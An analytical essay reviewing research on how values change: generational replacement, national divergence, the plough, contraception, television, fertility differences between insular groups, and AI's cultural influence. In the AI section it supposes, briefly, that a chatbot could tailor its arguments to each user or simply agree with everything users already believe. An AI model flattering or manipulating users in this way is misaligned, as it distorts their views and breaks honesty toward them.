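Attitudes to gay rights are the clearest exception to the pattern of settled views. Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting personal change on all six of their questions about gay rights, including same-sex marriage. They connect this with the issue's prominence and with a change among political leaders, as Barack Obama and other Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage and some Republicans followed. Support for legalising marijuana also rose considerably in these years, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. A fast change in average opinion is therefore weak evidence that adults are changing their minds.

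Age made a consistent difference on only 22 measures. On most of these, people aged 30 or under changed more, and on some, such as whether other people can be trusted, there was no sign of lasting change after 30. But on eight measures, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, older people changed more. People may not form a firm view on such questions until they have to face them. If much longer lives brought new stages of life, they might also give people new reasons to reconsider their views.

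Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, looked for a general rule about which opinions adults revise. They used 56 World Values Survey questions from eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and asked 802 people how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each one. For each question, they compared a model that used only people's year of birth with one that also let each generation change over time. The birth-year model did relatively better on sensitive topics such as abortion and euthanasia, perhaps because people hold these views more deeply or seldom hear anything that would make them reconsider. The relationship was modest, and most opinions had changed little in four decades.

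Acceptance of homosexuality showed large changes more consistently across the eight countries than any other opinion. In the United States, the model based on year of birth alone explained 67% as much variation as the fuller model. In Sweden, differences between generations and changes within them contributed about equally. So differences between generations contributed even on the issue where adults most clearly changed their minds.

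The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have found faster changes in data from volunteers who take tests on the Project Implicit website. Explicit bias is the preference for one group over another that people report. Implicit bias is measured by how quickly they sort words and pictures under different pairings, such as how much faster they are when "thin" is paired with "good" than when "fat" is. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, the fourth paper in their series, covers more than 7 million tests taken by Americans between 2007 and 2020. Explicit bias fell on all six topics, from 22% for age to 98% for race. Implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality and 26% for race, but hardly changed for age, disability or body weight.

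The trend then reversed. The working paper *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) reports that bias increased between 2021 and 2024 on all six topics and on a seventh, transgender identity. The largest increases were for sexuality, transgender identity, race and skin tone, where explicit bias rose by 10% to 108% and implicit bias by 6% to 13%. The percentages for explicit bias can exaggerate the change because some of these attitudes had been close to neutral. Younger people, whose bias had fallen most before 2020, showed larger increases than older people. Forecasts based on data up to 2016 had been accurate for the next four years, but similar forecasts failed after 2020.

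Only about 7% of adults are replaced by new ones in four years, so a national reversal this fast would mean that many people had changed their minds. But the volunteers are about 30 on average, and many who took the tests in 2024 would have been children when the series began. Charlesworth and colleagues weight the data to keep the mix of ages and other characteristics constant, but the 25-year-olds of 2024 are still different people from those of 2007. The reversal appeared across most demographic groups, which is better evidence that individuals changed.

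### Countries have moved apart

National values diverged overall between 1981 and 2022, according to an analysis that Hanson discusses in *World Value Drift*. It covered 40 World Values Survey questions and about 406,000 people in 76 countries. The gaps grew most on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group, such as whether homosexuality, euthanasia or divorce can be justified. Hanson's claim that the world is merging into one culture implies that countries should instead be growing more alike.

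The spread of national averages, measured by standard deviation, grew by 141% for views on homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. The share of Australians who thought obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% in their first survey to 18% in the latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Growing wealth doesn't seem to have the same effect everywhere, though a simple reading of Inglehart's theory would suggest that it does. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

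These figures are evidence against a single world culture among ordinary people. They are weaker evidence about the elites Hanson has in mind, because a national average can hide elite views. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, so the world may be dividing into a few regional blocs, which Hanson would still consider far too few.

The divergence could also be temporary. Suppose a value is spreading in two countries, the odds of holding it grow by 6% a year in both, and one country is 30 years ahead. When 5% of people in the later country hold the value, 23% do in the earlier one, a gap of 18 points. The gap widens to 41 points after 36 years but is down to 15 after 75 years. A researcher who saw only the first 36 years would conclude that the countries were diverging.

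The divergence slowed in the later surveys, which fits this account. But on the seven questions that diverged most, average views in Asia and Africa stayed fairly stable instead of following the West, and Pakistanis moved the opposite way on obedience. The World Values Survey scheduled its eighth round for 2024–2026, which should help show whether the gaps are still growing.

### What would settle the question

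The World Values Survey covers about forty years, less than one lifetime, and began after much of the change that followed the contraceptive pill. Changes that are nearly complete can also disappear from survey data. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Researchers who study only the questions still in use may miss some of the largest changes.

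People may also report what they think is acceptable rather than what they believe. On Project Implicit, explicit racial bias fell by 98% while implicit bias fell by 26%. That gap would fit with some people having learned to hide a preference, but the two tests may also measure different things. Concealment matters less for a norm than for a private value, because a norm depends partly on what people are willing to say in front of others.

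The meaning of a question can change too. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, confidence in the executive branch showed more lasting change than any other item, mainly because Obama replaced George W. Bush between two of the interviews. A question about sex before marriage may bring to mind an engaged couple in one decade and a couple who never plan to marry in another.

A better study would begin in childhood, since many views seem to be settled by 18, when people first become eligible for the General Social Survey. Kiley and Vaisey call for more surveys of children and adolescents for this reason. Researchers would need to follow several generations in many countries into old age, recording whom they learn from and what they think each question means. Even this wouldn't fully separate the effects of age from those of the historical period, because participants' ages and the calendar year advance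 together.

Researchers could learn more by comparing people of different ages who go through the same upheaval, such as emigrating or starting a new career. If 70-year-olds then revised their values as readily as 30-year-olds, that would suggest that older people's views are usually settled because their lives are, and that longer lives need not slow change much. If they didn't, researchers would still have to find out whether the cause was an ageing brain, which medicine might cure, or decades of habit, which longer lives would make worse.

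## Whether new technology causes values to change

When a technology and a new value spread in the same decades, the technology may have spread the value, the value may have helped spread the technology, or something else such as growing wealth may have caused both. Researchers can best separate these possibilities when they can compare people the technology reached early with people it reached much later. Economists have found such comparisons for the plough, whose effects built up over many centuries, and for television, which seems to have changed attitudes within three years. Contraception improved gradually across a whole country, so the best-known study of it relies on a model instead.

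### The plough

Around 2000, 3.6% of people in Iceland and 99.6% in Egypt agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The economist Ester Boserup suggested in 1970 that differences like this go back partly to farming tools. A woman can use a hoe without great strength and put it down to look after a child. A plough takes upper-body strength to pull, or to control the animal pulling it, and is dangerous around small children. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which women usually did. In Boserup's account, men therefore took over the field work where farmers used ploughs, and people came to believe that women belonged at home.

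In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested whether past use of the plough affected later gender roles. They matched each of 7,612 living languages to one of the 1,265 pre-industrial societies in the Ethnographic Atlas, then used maps of languages and population to estimate the share of each country's people who descend from plough users. They compared countries that have similar incomes today and whose ancestral populations had similar land, climate, animals and political organisation. The share of women who were in the labour force in 2000 was 12.4 percentage points lower where everyone descends from plough users than where nobody does. The average across countries was about 51%.

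A comparison of countries can't show whether people still hold the old belief or merely live under laws and labour markets that it helped to shape. The daughters of immigrants to the United States all live under American laws, but they learned from parents with different traditions. If only laws and labour markets mattered, whether their ancestors used the plough should make no difference among them.

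| Women compared | Gap in labour force participation between plough and non-plough ancestry (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Women in different countries | 12.4 |
| Women from different ethnic groups in the same district, in eight countries | 4.0 |
| All daughters of immigrants to the United States | 4.3 to 6.2 |
| Married daughters of immigrants | 9.4 to 13.6 |
| Married women, by the ancestry of their husbands' parents | 4.5 to 6.5 |

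Alesina and colleagues use the figures for all daughters to suggest that inherited beliefs account for roughly 35–50% of the gap between countries. Attitudes among the children of immigrants in Europe give a similar share. But the gap among married daughters is about as large as the gap between countries, so the share depends heavily on which women one compares. Immigrants also aren't a random sample of people in their home countries, and families who live near others from the same country may recreate some of their old surroundings.

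The causation might also run the other way, if societies that already kept women at home were quicker to take up the plough. To deal with this, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughing helps more with wheat, barley and rye than with millet and sorghum. They predicted plough use from which of these crops would grow on each people's ancestral land, and got an even larger gap of about 22 points. This method works only if the crops affect women's work through the plough alone. Yet land suited to millet and sorghum is associated with more women in work today, but not with less use of the plough. Such land seems to be connected with women's work in some other way, and the same could be true of land suited to wheat.

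Even if the estimate is right, ancestral plough use accounts for only 6% of the variation in women's work between countries. Ancestral plough use also hasn't prevented rapid change. Between 1950 and 1970, the share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46%. That 21-point rise is larger than the plough's estimated effect on the difference between countries.

### Contraception

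In 1900, only 6% of American women had had premarital sex by the age of 19, compared with about 75% a century later. Approval of premarital sex lagged behind the practice. In 1968, about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women thought it was only sometimes wrong or not wrong at all. By 1983, these figures were 73% and 45%.

Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014), in *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, model this as the result of safer sex. In their model, a girl has premarital sex if her enjoyment of it is greater than

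r(C + S − P)

Here r is the chance of pregnancy, C is a girl's loss of earnings and marriage prospects from a birth outside marriage, and S is the shame her parents have taught her to feel about it. P is how much of that shame disappears because her friends are having sex too. The study's figures imply that r, measured over a sexually active girl's teenage years, fell from 45% in 1900 to 20% around 2000. If the terms in brackets add up to 10, the expected loss from sex falls from 4.5 to 2. A girl who puts the benefit at 3 would wait in 1900 but not in 2000, even if her parents had taught her the same amount of shame.

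Parents also have less reason to teach shame as sex becomes safer. If r is the probability that a girl who has sex becomes pregnant, an extra unit of shame raises the expected penalty for sex by only r, and each girl it deters would have become pregnant only with probability r. The benefit of teaching shame therefore depends on r², which falls from about 0.20 to 0.04. But safer sex may also bring more girls close to the point where a little extra shame would change their minds, which makes teaching it more worthwhile. In the model, these two effects cancel out until the 1980s, after which parents' efforts drop sharply. A steadily improving technology can therefore leave a norm's enforcement almost unchanged for decades and then weaken it quickly.

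Churches and governments had similar reasons to shame people for premarital sex, because they often had to support unmarried mothers and abandoned children. Between 1710 and 1750, 69% of criminal cases in New Haven were for premarital sex. In an extension of the model, a church or state decides how hard to work at making parents ashamed of a daughter's pregnancy. Safer sex also makes this effort less worthwhile. France is a rough historical check. After 1804, French law stopped officials from asking who a child's father was, and hospitals had to accept abandoned children. By 1816, about 40% of births in Paris were outside marriage, though many of the mothers had come from elsewhere to give birth. Contraception hadn't improved, but the law had changed who had to support the children.

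In the model, the share of girls who have premarital sex rises from 26% to 64%. It would still have reached 53% if parents had kept teaching as much shame as in 1900, so most of the rise comes directly from the lower risk. Approval lags behind practice because Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues infer each generation's approval from its practice, then average over the three generations alive at the time. The lag therefore comes entirely from cohort replacement.

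This study provides weaker evidence of a cause than the others. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit American data from around 2000, so the model shows that safer sex could have produced much of the change, not that it did. Its starting figure of 26% is also far above the real 6%. The fall in risk was only partly technological. The pill had little effect on teenagers because few used it. The share of sexually active teenagers using some form of contraception rose from 40% to 80%, but this required adults willing to tell them about it and supply it. More liberal values may therefore have helped make sex safer, as well as resulting from it.

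### Television and the internet

The plough and contraception changed the consequences of following or breaking a norm. Television can show people how others live without changing those consequences. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed individuals in rural India for three years, while cable television was reaching villages at different times, to see whether attitudes changed when it arrived. In villages that got cable, women reported finding domestic violence acceptable in fewer situations and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. More girls enrolled in school, and women had fewer births, mainly because they waited longer between them. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education.

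Cable companies may have preferred villages that were already modernising, though Jensen and Oster argue that earlier trends don't explain their results. It is harder to rule out that viewers learned from television which answers city people consider respectable, and gave those to the interviewer. The changes in schooling and births make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Three years is also too short to show whether the new attitudes lasted.

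Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied a longer period in *Soap Operas and Fertility*. The Brazilian network Globo, which made nearly all the country's popular soap operas, reached different areas at different times from the 1960s onwards. Most of the leading women in its soaps had one child or none, while Brazilian women at the time typically had several. Once an area received Globo, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 5%, with larger effects among poorer women. La Ferrara and her colleagues found no sign that this was because Globo went first to places where families were about to shrink anyway. Parents who could receive Globo were also more likely to name their children after soap characters, which suggests that viewers were copying people they admired, rather than just spending their evenings differently.

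Neither study shows that the programmes persuaded anyone by argument. Prestige bias is enough to explain the results, since the characters were glamorous and successful. The Brazilian study also measured births, which can fall because couples learn that small families are possible, without any change in what they think is good.

Researchers have mostly studied the internet's effects on politics and wellbeing. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021) matched the spread of 3G mobile networks to surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, they report that mobile internet reduced approval of governments, but only where the internet was uncensored. Areas may have gained coverage for reasons that also affected politics, such as economic growth. The main limitation is that the surveys asked about opinions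 of government, which can change while values stay the same. For example, someone who has always valued honesty may stop supporting a minister after learning that he takes bribes. Researchers could test whether mobile internet changes values by applying the same method to questions on obedience, religion or the treatment of women.

### Why a norm can outlast its cause

Few of the immigrants' daughters had ever used a plough, but Alesina and colleagues suggest several reasons why the belief could survive without the plough. Parents pass on simple rules because working out the best choice in every situation takes too much effort, and a rule such as "a woman's place is at home" is easy to apply in a city. People who hold the belief also write it into property and voting laws. And a country where few women look for jobs may specialise in heavy industry, which then has few jobs to offer them.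 Conformist bias, the tendency to copy the majority, also helps the belief survive.

These reasons apply to some peoples more than others. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) examines when it makes sense to rely on tradition. Suppose that a young farmer who works things out for himself chooses well 80% of the time, and that his parents' methods suited their own climate. If there is a 10% chance that the climate has changed since their time, copying them works 90% of the time, so he should copy. If the chance is 40%, copying works only 60% of the time, and he should think for himself. Only change between generations makes the parents' methods out of date, so copying can still work in a climate that varies wildly from year to year, as long as it varies in the same way for parents and children.

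Giuliano and Nunn used climate records from 500 to 1900, divided into twenty-year generations. People whose ancestors lived with more climate variation between generations say that tradition matters less to them. Their customs, including those about women's work, have also persisted less.

New technology can make parents' lessons out of date, much as a changing climate did, so people may come to rely less on tradition. But the reliance on tradition that Giuliano and Nunn measured formed over 1,400 years, and their result doesn't show how quickly it can change. If it changes slowly, two societies that receive the same technology at the same time could respond differently for generations.

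### Nearby places are not independent evidence

Neighbouring countries tend to have similar climates and similar histories of plough use. For example, nearly all of Europe used the plough, while most of sub-Saharan Africa didn't. Neighbouring countries also share religions, trade and histories of conquest, so a comparison of 165 countries doesn't provide 165 independent observations.

The economic historian Morgan Kelly examined more than two dozen studies of historical persistence in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). He replaced their historical variables with random numbers that were similar for nearby places. These numbers often predicted the modern outcomes at least as well as the real variables did. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple controls for broad geographical trends to a similar set of studies. The effects typically fell by more than half, and most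 were no longer statistically significant.

Similarity between neighbouring countries could make the plough estimate of 12.4 points much less certain. Its standard error, a measure of its likely error from chance, is 3.0 points if the 165 countries count as independent. If neighbours were so alike that the 165 countries provided only as much information as 33 independent ones, the standard error would be √5 times as large, or 6.6 points. The 95% confidence interval would then run from just below zero to about 25 points.

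Defenders of these studies, including the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, have replied that a good study doesn't depend on a single correlation. The plough result changes little if one leaves out sub-Saharan Africa, or if one leaves out both Europe and the countries Europeans settled. Comparing women of different ancestry in the same district is a better answer to Kelly, because a trend across continents can't explain a difference between them. That difference is only 4.0 points, however. Another comparison within countries, in which people's ancestry could only be guessed from where they lived, found less equal attitudes but essentially no gap in women's work.

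The evidence from immigrants' daughters only partly answers this objection. The daughters all live in the United States, but their families come from countries that were neighbours, so a tradition of ploughing could stand in for any other old difference between regions. The plough probably did affect beliefs about women, since several kinds of comparison find an effect in the same direction, but the effect may well be much smaller than 12.4 points. Giuliano and Nunn's result needs similar caution, because neighbouring peoples had similar climates. Old regional differences are less of a problem for the television studies, which measure what changed when the signal arrived.

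### How far these cases carry over to AI

AI could change what a norm is useful for, as contraception did. In many societies, people shame those who neglect their ageing parents, because the parents would suffer without their children's help. If machines cared for old people well, neglect would do less harm and neighbours would have less reason to condemn it. On the contraception model, people would change their behaviour first and what they approve of later, perhaps after a long period in which the norm seemed unaffected.

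The plough is a poor guide to how fast this might happen, because farming peoples had centuries to adjust to it. If AI changed most people's work within ten years, the large majority of adults would still have grown up with the old norms. Many people might then live in ways they disapproved of. The Indian results suggest that attitudes can change faster when people see another way of life than when change depends on a new generation growing up.

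Unlike a television character, an AI system can also talk with people. If someone asks it why a woman might not want a family, it can answer, find out what troubles them about the idea, and choose arguments that suit them. It could also agree with everything they already believe and make them surer of it. Globo's viewers all saw the same small families, so their behaviour moved in one direction. An AI system may tell each user something different, so the television studies don't establish which way it would move values, or whether it would move everyone's in the same direction. AI systems also differ from the plough in that a developer can change how one talks to millions of people overnight.

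A randomised trial could separate the effects of AI's practical help from those of conversation with it. Researchers would need about 300 villages where few people use AI yet, far enough apart that they wouldn't influence one another much. They would randomly assign the villages to three groups of 100. People in the first group would get a system that helps with farming, forms and schoolwork but won't discuss how to live. The second group would get the same system without that restriction, and the third would get nothing for three years.

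Each year, researchers would ask 50 people in every village about obedience, religion, the role of women and duties to parents. They would include people who never used the system, to see whether new values spread to them from users. They would also record school enrolment, marriages and money sent to parents, because people can change their answers without changing how they live. If views within a village were only modestly correlated (0.05), the trial could reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points between any two groups. A lottery would decide which villages got which system, so old regional differences wouldn't bias the result, though they might bias the plough study.

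After three years, researchers could withdraw the unrestricted system from half the villages that had it and keep questioning people there for another ten. This would show whether the conversations had a lasting effect on people's values or whether their answers drifted back once the system was gone. But AI would probably reach all 300 villages by other routes long before the ten years were over.

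## Whether differences in birth rates still select between cultures

Robin Hanson treats falling fertility as the clearest sign that modern norms have become maladaptive. On Overcoming Bias, he also calls differences in fertility "our main remaining cultural selection pressure", though he says it takes centuries to have much effect. If he is right about both, the mainstream culture will shrink until insular groups with large families replace it.

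### How far fertility has fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. The world rate was 5 in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). *UN agency* (2026), a Philippine news report on the UN Population Fund's latest figures, gives a current rate of 2.2 worldwide and 1.8 in Asia and the Pacific. Rates of 4 or more remain common in Africa. A rich country needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its population steady. The world needs about 2.2, because more girls die young in poorer countries and some parents abort female fetuses.

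The UN Population Division's latest projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, give an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% in the UN's projections a decade earlier. In the central projection, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084.

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who co-wrote the model of contraception and shame, thinks the peak will come much sooner. He and Patrick Norrick argue in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that humanity has probably already fallen below replacement fertility. They estimate that world fertility is at most 2.19, against a replacement rate of 2.20, and expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. They accept that the gap between the two rates is within measurement error. *Global fertility rates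 fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris 2026) gives better evidence for their view, reporting that recent births in 37 countries were 9.3% below the UN's projections.

The UN also expects fertility to recover somewhat in countries where it is very low. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, find little support for a lasting recovery. By 2006, fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman in 55 countries and territories. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those have since dropped back below 1.5. So the first part of Hanson's forecast, a shrinking population, is close to what demographers expect.

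### Why people are having fewer children

Low fertility is evidence of maladaptive drift only if changing norms caused it, and it could have several other causes. Parents may be responding sensibly to the cost of housing and childcare, although people with more money don't reliably have more children. In Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, fertility fell from 1.24 to 0.87 in a decade. Rising house prices also have mixed effects on fertility, since they make owners richer and renters poorer.

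Contraception is another possible explanation for falling birth rates. Natural selection gave people a strong desire for sex, which once produced plenty of children whether or not anybody wanted a large family. Once contraception broke that link, keeping birth rates high would have required a stronger cultural desire for children, which mostly didn't develop. On this account, birth rates fell because norms stayed the same when circumstances changed, rather than because norms drifted. But contraception can't easily explain recent falls in countries where nearly everyone could already get it.

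Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in birth rates is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Longer education delays parenthood and raises the income that mothers give up, but if this were the main cause, the most educated women would probably account for most of the fall.

That pattern fits imitation better, since poorer women may be copying the small families of more prestigious people. Imitation is the explanation closest to maladaptive drift. Of three popular explanations, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick prefer changing preferences and norms to smartphones and house prices, but "more by elimination than by conviction". They also expect richer and better educated people in each country to eventually have more children than everyone else. If that happens and people keep copying the prestigious, imitation should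 start to raise fertility.

Some people want children but can't find a suitable partner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick describe a mismatch between women's position outside the home and men's inside it. They think smartphones, which may reduce the time people spend together in person, have sped up the fall in fertility more than caused it. To the extent that difficulty finding a partner explains low fertility, people are having fewer children than they want, and births could rise without a change in values.

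They suggest "modernity itself" as the cause, though they call this speculative. On this view, a third child is a heavy burden in a society of large organisations and formal credentials, while remaining childless has few drawbacks. This is close to Ian Morris's view that people come to hold the values that suit their economy. Hanson could still call such norms maladaptive, because a society that follows them shrinks, but weak selection would not have produced them.

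Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also separated a worldwide trend from the trends of 236 individual countries and territories. The worldwide component peaked in 1978, and the country trends now push fertility down. This can still fit Hanson's view that a single world culture sets the norms, because 219 of the country trends point down, which would also happen if the same culture reached different countries at different times.

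### How fast an insular group can grow

A group that recruits only through births grows each generation by

growth = surviving children per woman × share who stay / 2

We divide by two because a woman's children have to replace a man as well as her. The table uses 25-year generations and starts with 400,000 people, roughly the number of Amish.

| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Doubling time | Time to reach 10 billion |
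|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | × 2.55 | about 18.5 years | about 270 years |
| 4 | 70% | × 1.4 | about 51.5 years | about 750 years |
| 3 | 60% | × 0.9 | never doubles | never |

Hanson says the Amish and Haredim double in number every twenty years. At that rate, 400,000 people would become 10 billion in about 290 years. The starting number hardly matters, since a group ten times as large would get there only 66 years sooner.

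For a group to double every twenty years, the number of children per woman times the share of children who stay in the group must equal about 4.8. Six children per woman would be enough if 79% stayed, and five would be enough if 95% stayed. Four would be too few even if nobody left. Hanson gives no figures for births or retention, so we can't tell from his doubling time whether either is falling.

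Even a slow fall in family size would make the forecast wrong. Suppose a group starts with six children per woman, 85% of children stay in the group, and family size drops by a tenth each generation. The group grows for 225 years, peaks at about 41 million people, far short of 10 billion, and then shrinks.

Fertility has also fallen in less insular religious groups. In the United States, the National Survey of Family Growth found that completed family size fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s, among the religious and the non-religious alike. The share of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Fertility has fallen even in countries with strong religious institutions, such as Iran, where it was 1.35 children per woman in 2025. None of these populations is a strict sect that keeps its children out of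 mainstream schools, so they are weak evidence about the Amish, but their falling fertility suggests that religion without insularity isn't enough to keep birth rates high.

### Would inherited fertility reverse the decline?

Selection might also raise fertility inside the mainstream. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, start from the fact that most children come from larger-than-average families. If half of women have one child and half have three, the average is two, but three-quarters of children grow up in three-child families. If those children inherit some of whatever led their parents to have large families, the next generation will have slightly more children on average than the last.

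Collins and Page replaced the UN's assumption about low-fertility countries with this equation:

change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family that a child grows up in. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. Studies of twins and families in modern populations mostly put it between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly one more than f. So in their model fertility rises by 0.3 children per woman every thirty years, and a country at 1.6 gets back to 2.1 in fifty years.

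For 2100, this gave world fertility of 2.21 instead of 1.82, and 12.4 billion people instead of 11.3 billion. European fertility reached 2.46.

In Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson contrasts this forecast with other papers suggesting that selection may be too weak to overcome a cultural decline. Their central point is that the population can still shrink when parents pass on high fertility. In the last row of the table, women in the high-fertility group have three children and 60% of those children stay. If everyone else has 1.4 children and nobody converts to the high-fertility group, that group shrinks by 10% a generation. It still shrinks more slowly than the rest would on their own, so it settles at a quarter of the population. Daughters of large families continue to have more children than other women, on average, while the total population falls towards zero.

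The two sides differ mainly over whether anything keeps lowering fertility. Collins and Page explicitly assume no new shocks and no new lifestyles for people to copy, so in their equation inheritance is the only systematic force on fertility once a country has finished its transition, and it raises fertility. The critics allow for children abandoning their parents' ways and for even high-fertility groups coming to want fewer children. A culturally driven fall in fertility of only 0.01 children per woman a year would cancel the whole effect of selection in Collins and Page's model.

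The record since 2006 favours the critics so far. If selection had been the only force, fertility in the 55 countries that Ciganda and colleagues examined should have risen by about 0.2 in twenty years. In more than half of them, fertility is now at or below its lowest level up to 2006. However, twenty years is less than a generation, and the effects of selection accumulate, unlike those of a single cultural shock. A coauthor of the heritability paper replied to Hanson that anyone who attributes a long decline to culture has to explain how culture keeps overcoming a cumulative force.

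Fertility could stay low despite selection if culture keeps changing. Collins and Page describe a model by Kolk and others in which people inherit a preference for larger or smaller families but pick up lifestyles from role models. A new low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly, then fertility recovers as those who resist it multiply, unless another such lifestyle arrives first. Collins and Page doubt that new ones can keep arriving forever. People in rich countries already have nearly complete control over births, and women work almost as much as men, so the next shock would have to be of a new kind, perhaps smartphones.

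Hanson is suspicious because no such rebound saved the Greek or Roman empires. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Danish twin studies suggest that genes explained almost none of the variation in women's family size before the modern fall in births. If the same was true in Rome, selection would have had little genetic variation to act on.

A genetic rebound in birth rates would be irrelevant to selection between cultures, because it would favour people disposed to have children under modern norms and could leave those norms unchanged.

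### Births against imitation and AI

Birth rates select between cultures only to the extent that children keep the culture they were born into. On his blog On Memetics, Tim Tyler compares ideas that spread while reducing births to parasites that sterilise their hosts.

Births are now shifting the world's population most towards Africa, whose share the IMF expects to rise from 19% in 2025 to 26% in 2050. The odds that a person lives in Africa would therefore grow by about 1.6% a year. The odds that a Briton approves of premarital sex grew by about 4% a year, and of same-sex relations by about 6%, and nobody attributes these changes to liberal Britons having more children. So imitation and argument have changed some values roughly two to four times as fast as births are changing the continents' shares of the world's population. African values may also change as the continent grows richer.

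A group that doubles every twenty years grows by 3.5% a year, almost as fast as the British change, but it starts small. After a century at that rate, 400,000 people would become 12.8 million, or about one person in 800 if the world then has 10 billion. For most of the forecast's 290 years, the insular groups would be a small minority within a much larger culture, and their growth would depend on how many of their children that culture attracts. The Amish and Haredim have so far resisted this attraction by limiting contact with the larger culture.

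AI could affect selection through birth rates long before the groups became large. A forecast that holds technology fixed for 290 years, longer than the time since the Industrial Revolution began, deserves little confidence. Collins and Page list robotics, artificial intelligence and very attractive virtual reality among the things that could change the path of fertility, and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that AI could change their outlook.

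The direction of AI's effect is hard to guess. Under the cost explanation, families should grow if AI made people rich and took over much of the work of raising children. If people came to prefer artificial company, fewer would find partners. An insular community might find it harder to keep its teenagers if any cheap device could answer their questions about the outside world, or easier if it had its own AI teachers. Any of these effects could appear within one generation. At Hanson's growth rate, the Amish would still number fewer than a million by then.

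### What would support or undermine the forecast

A regular count of births and departures among the Amish and Haredim would be the most useful evidence. If children per woman multiplied by the share who stay remained near 4.8 for another two generations, while the groups grew richer and ran out of cheap farmland or state support, Hanson's forecast would look much stronger. If the figure fell towards 2, the groups would stop growing and couldn't come to dominate the world's population. Data on how many children the leavers have would also help. If they and their descendants kept having large families, the mainstream could recover without anyone joining the Amish or Haredim.

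A sustained return to replacement fertility in several countries that had been below 1.5 births per woman would be evidence against his view, particularly if it lasted more than a generation and didn't depend on immigration. A ten-year rise would not be, since most past recoveries faded. His prediction that innovation will stop should be tested separately, by checking whether countries with shrinking workforces keep inventing at the same rate.

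Places where AI or public money had removed most of the cost of raising children could provide better evidence on the causes of low fertility. If people there still had 1.3 children on average and said they wanted no more, cost would be a poor explanation, and Hanson's emphasis on norms and status would gain support. If they returned to having two or three, the norms he blames may have been a sensible response to the cost of raising children.

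## What AI is already doing to the values people express and hold

Differences in birth rates take generations to change a culture. AI could change one faster, because hundreds of millions of people already use systems such as ChatGPT every week. If these systems are affecting values, early signs should appear in what people write and in the views they report to researchers. Researchers have so far learned most about AI's effects on wording, less about its effects on ideas and opinions, and very little about its effects on values.

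Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, argue that AI is changing the three parts of cultural evolution. It adds variation, because programs can produce new images, designs and strategies. It changes transmission, because people learn from chatbots as they would from a teacher or a book. And it changes selection, because recommendation systems influence which people, songs and opinions users see.

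Machines were selecting what people see long before chatbots. A system that ranks items by popularity has something like a built-in conformist bias, and the "who to follow" feature on X mostly helped accounts that were already popular. Platforms also earn money from attention, so they tend to promote emotional and moral content. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that this leads people to overestimate how much others approve of moral outrage. That mistake could strengthen a norm that few people privately support.

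People also select among the things machines produce. Developers pay raters to judge a language model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones the raters preferred. The tastes of these tens of thousands of raters can reach a vast number of users who never chose them as role models.

### A new author or a new kind of library

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) classes large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, while leaving most of it out. A language model does something similar for text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. The paper argues that it is therefore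 a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents.

This view is closer to "machine culture" than it first appears, because Brinkmann and colleagues also say that language models mainly learn to reproduce what people have written. Their best example of a machine that makes culture is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying any human games. But the two views raise different worries about values. If models mostly pass on what people wrote, it matters whose values they pass on and which ones get lost. Values that no person ever held could spread if models start to originate them.

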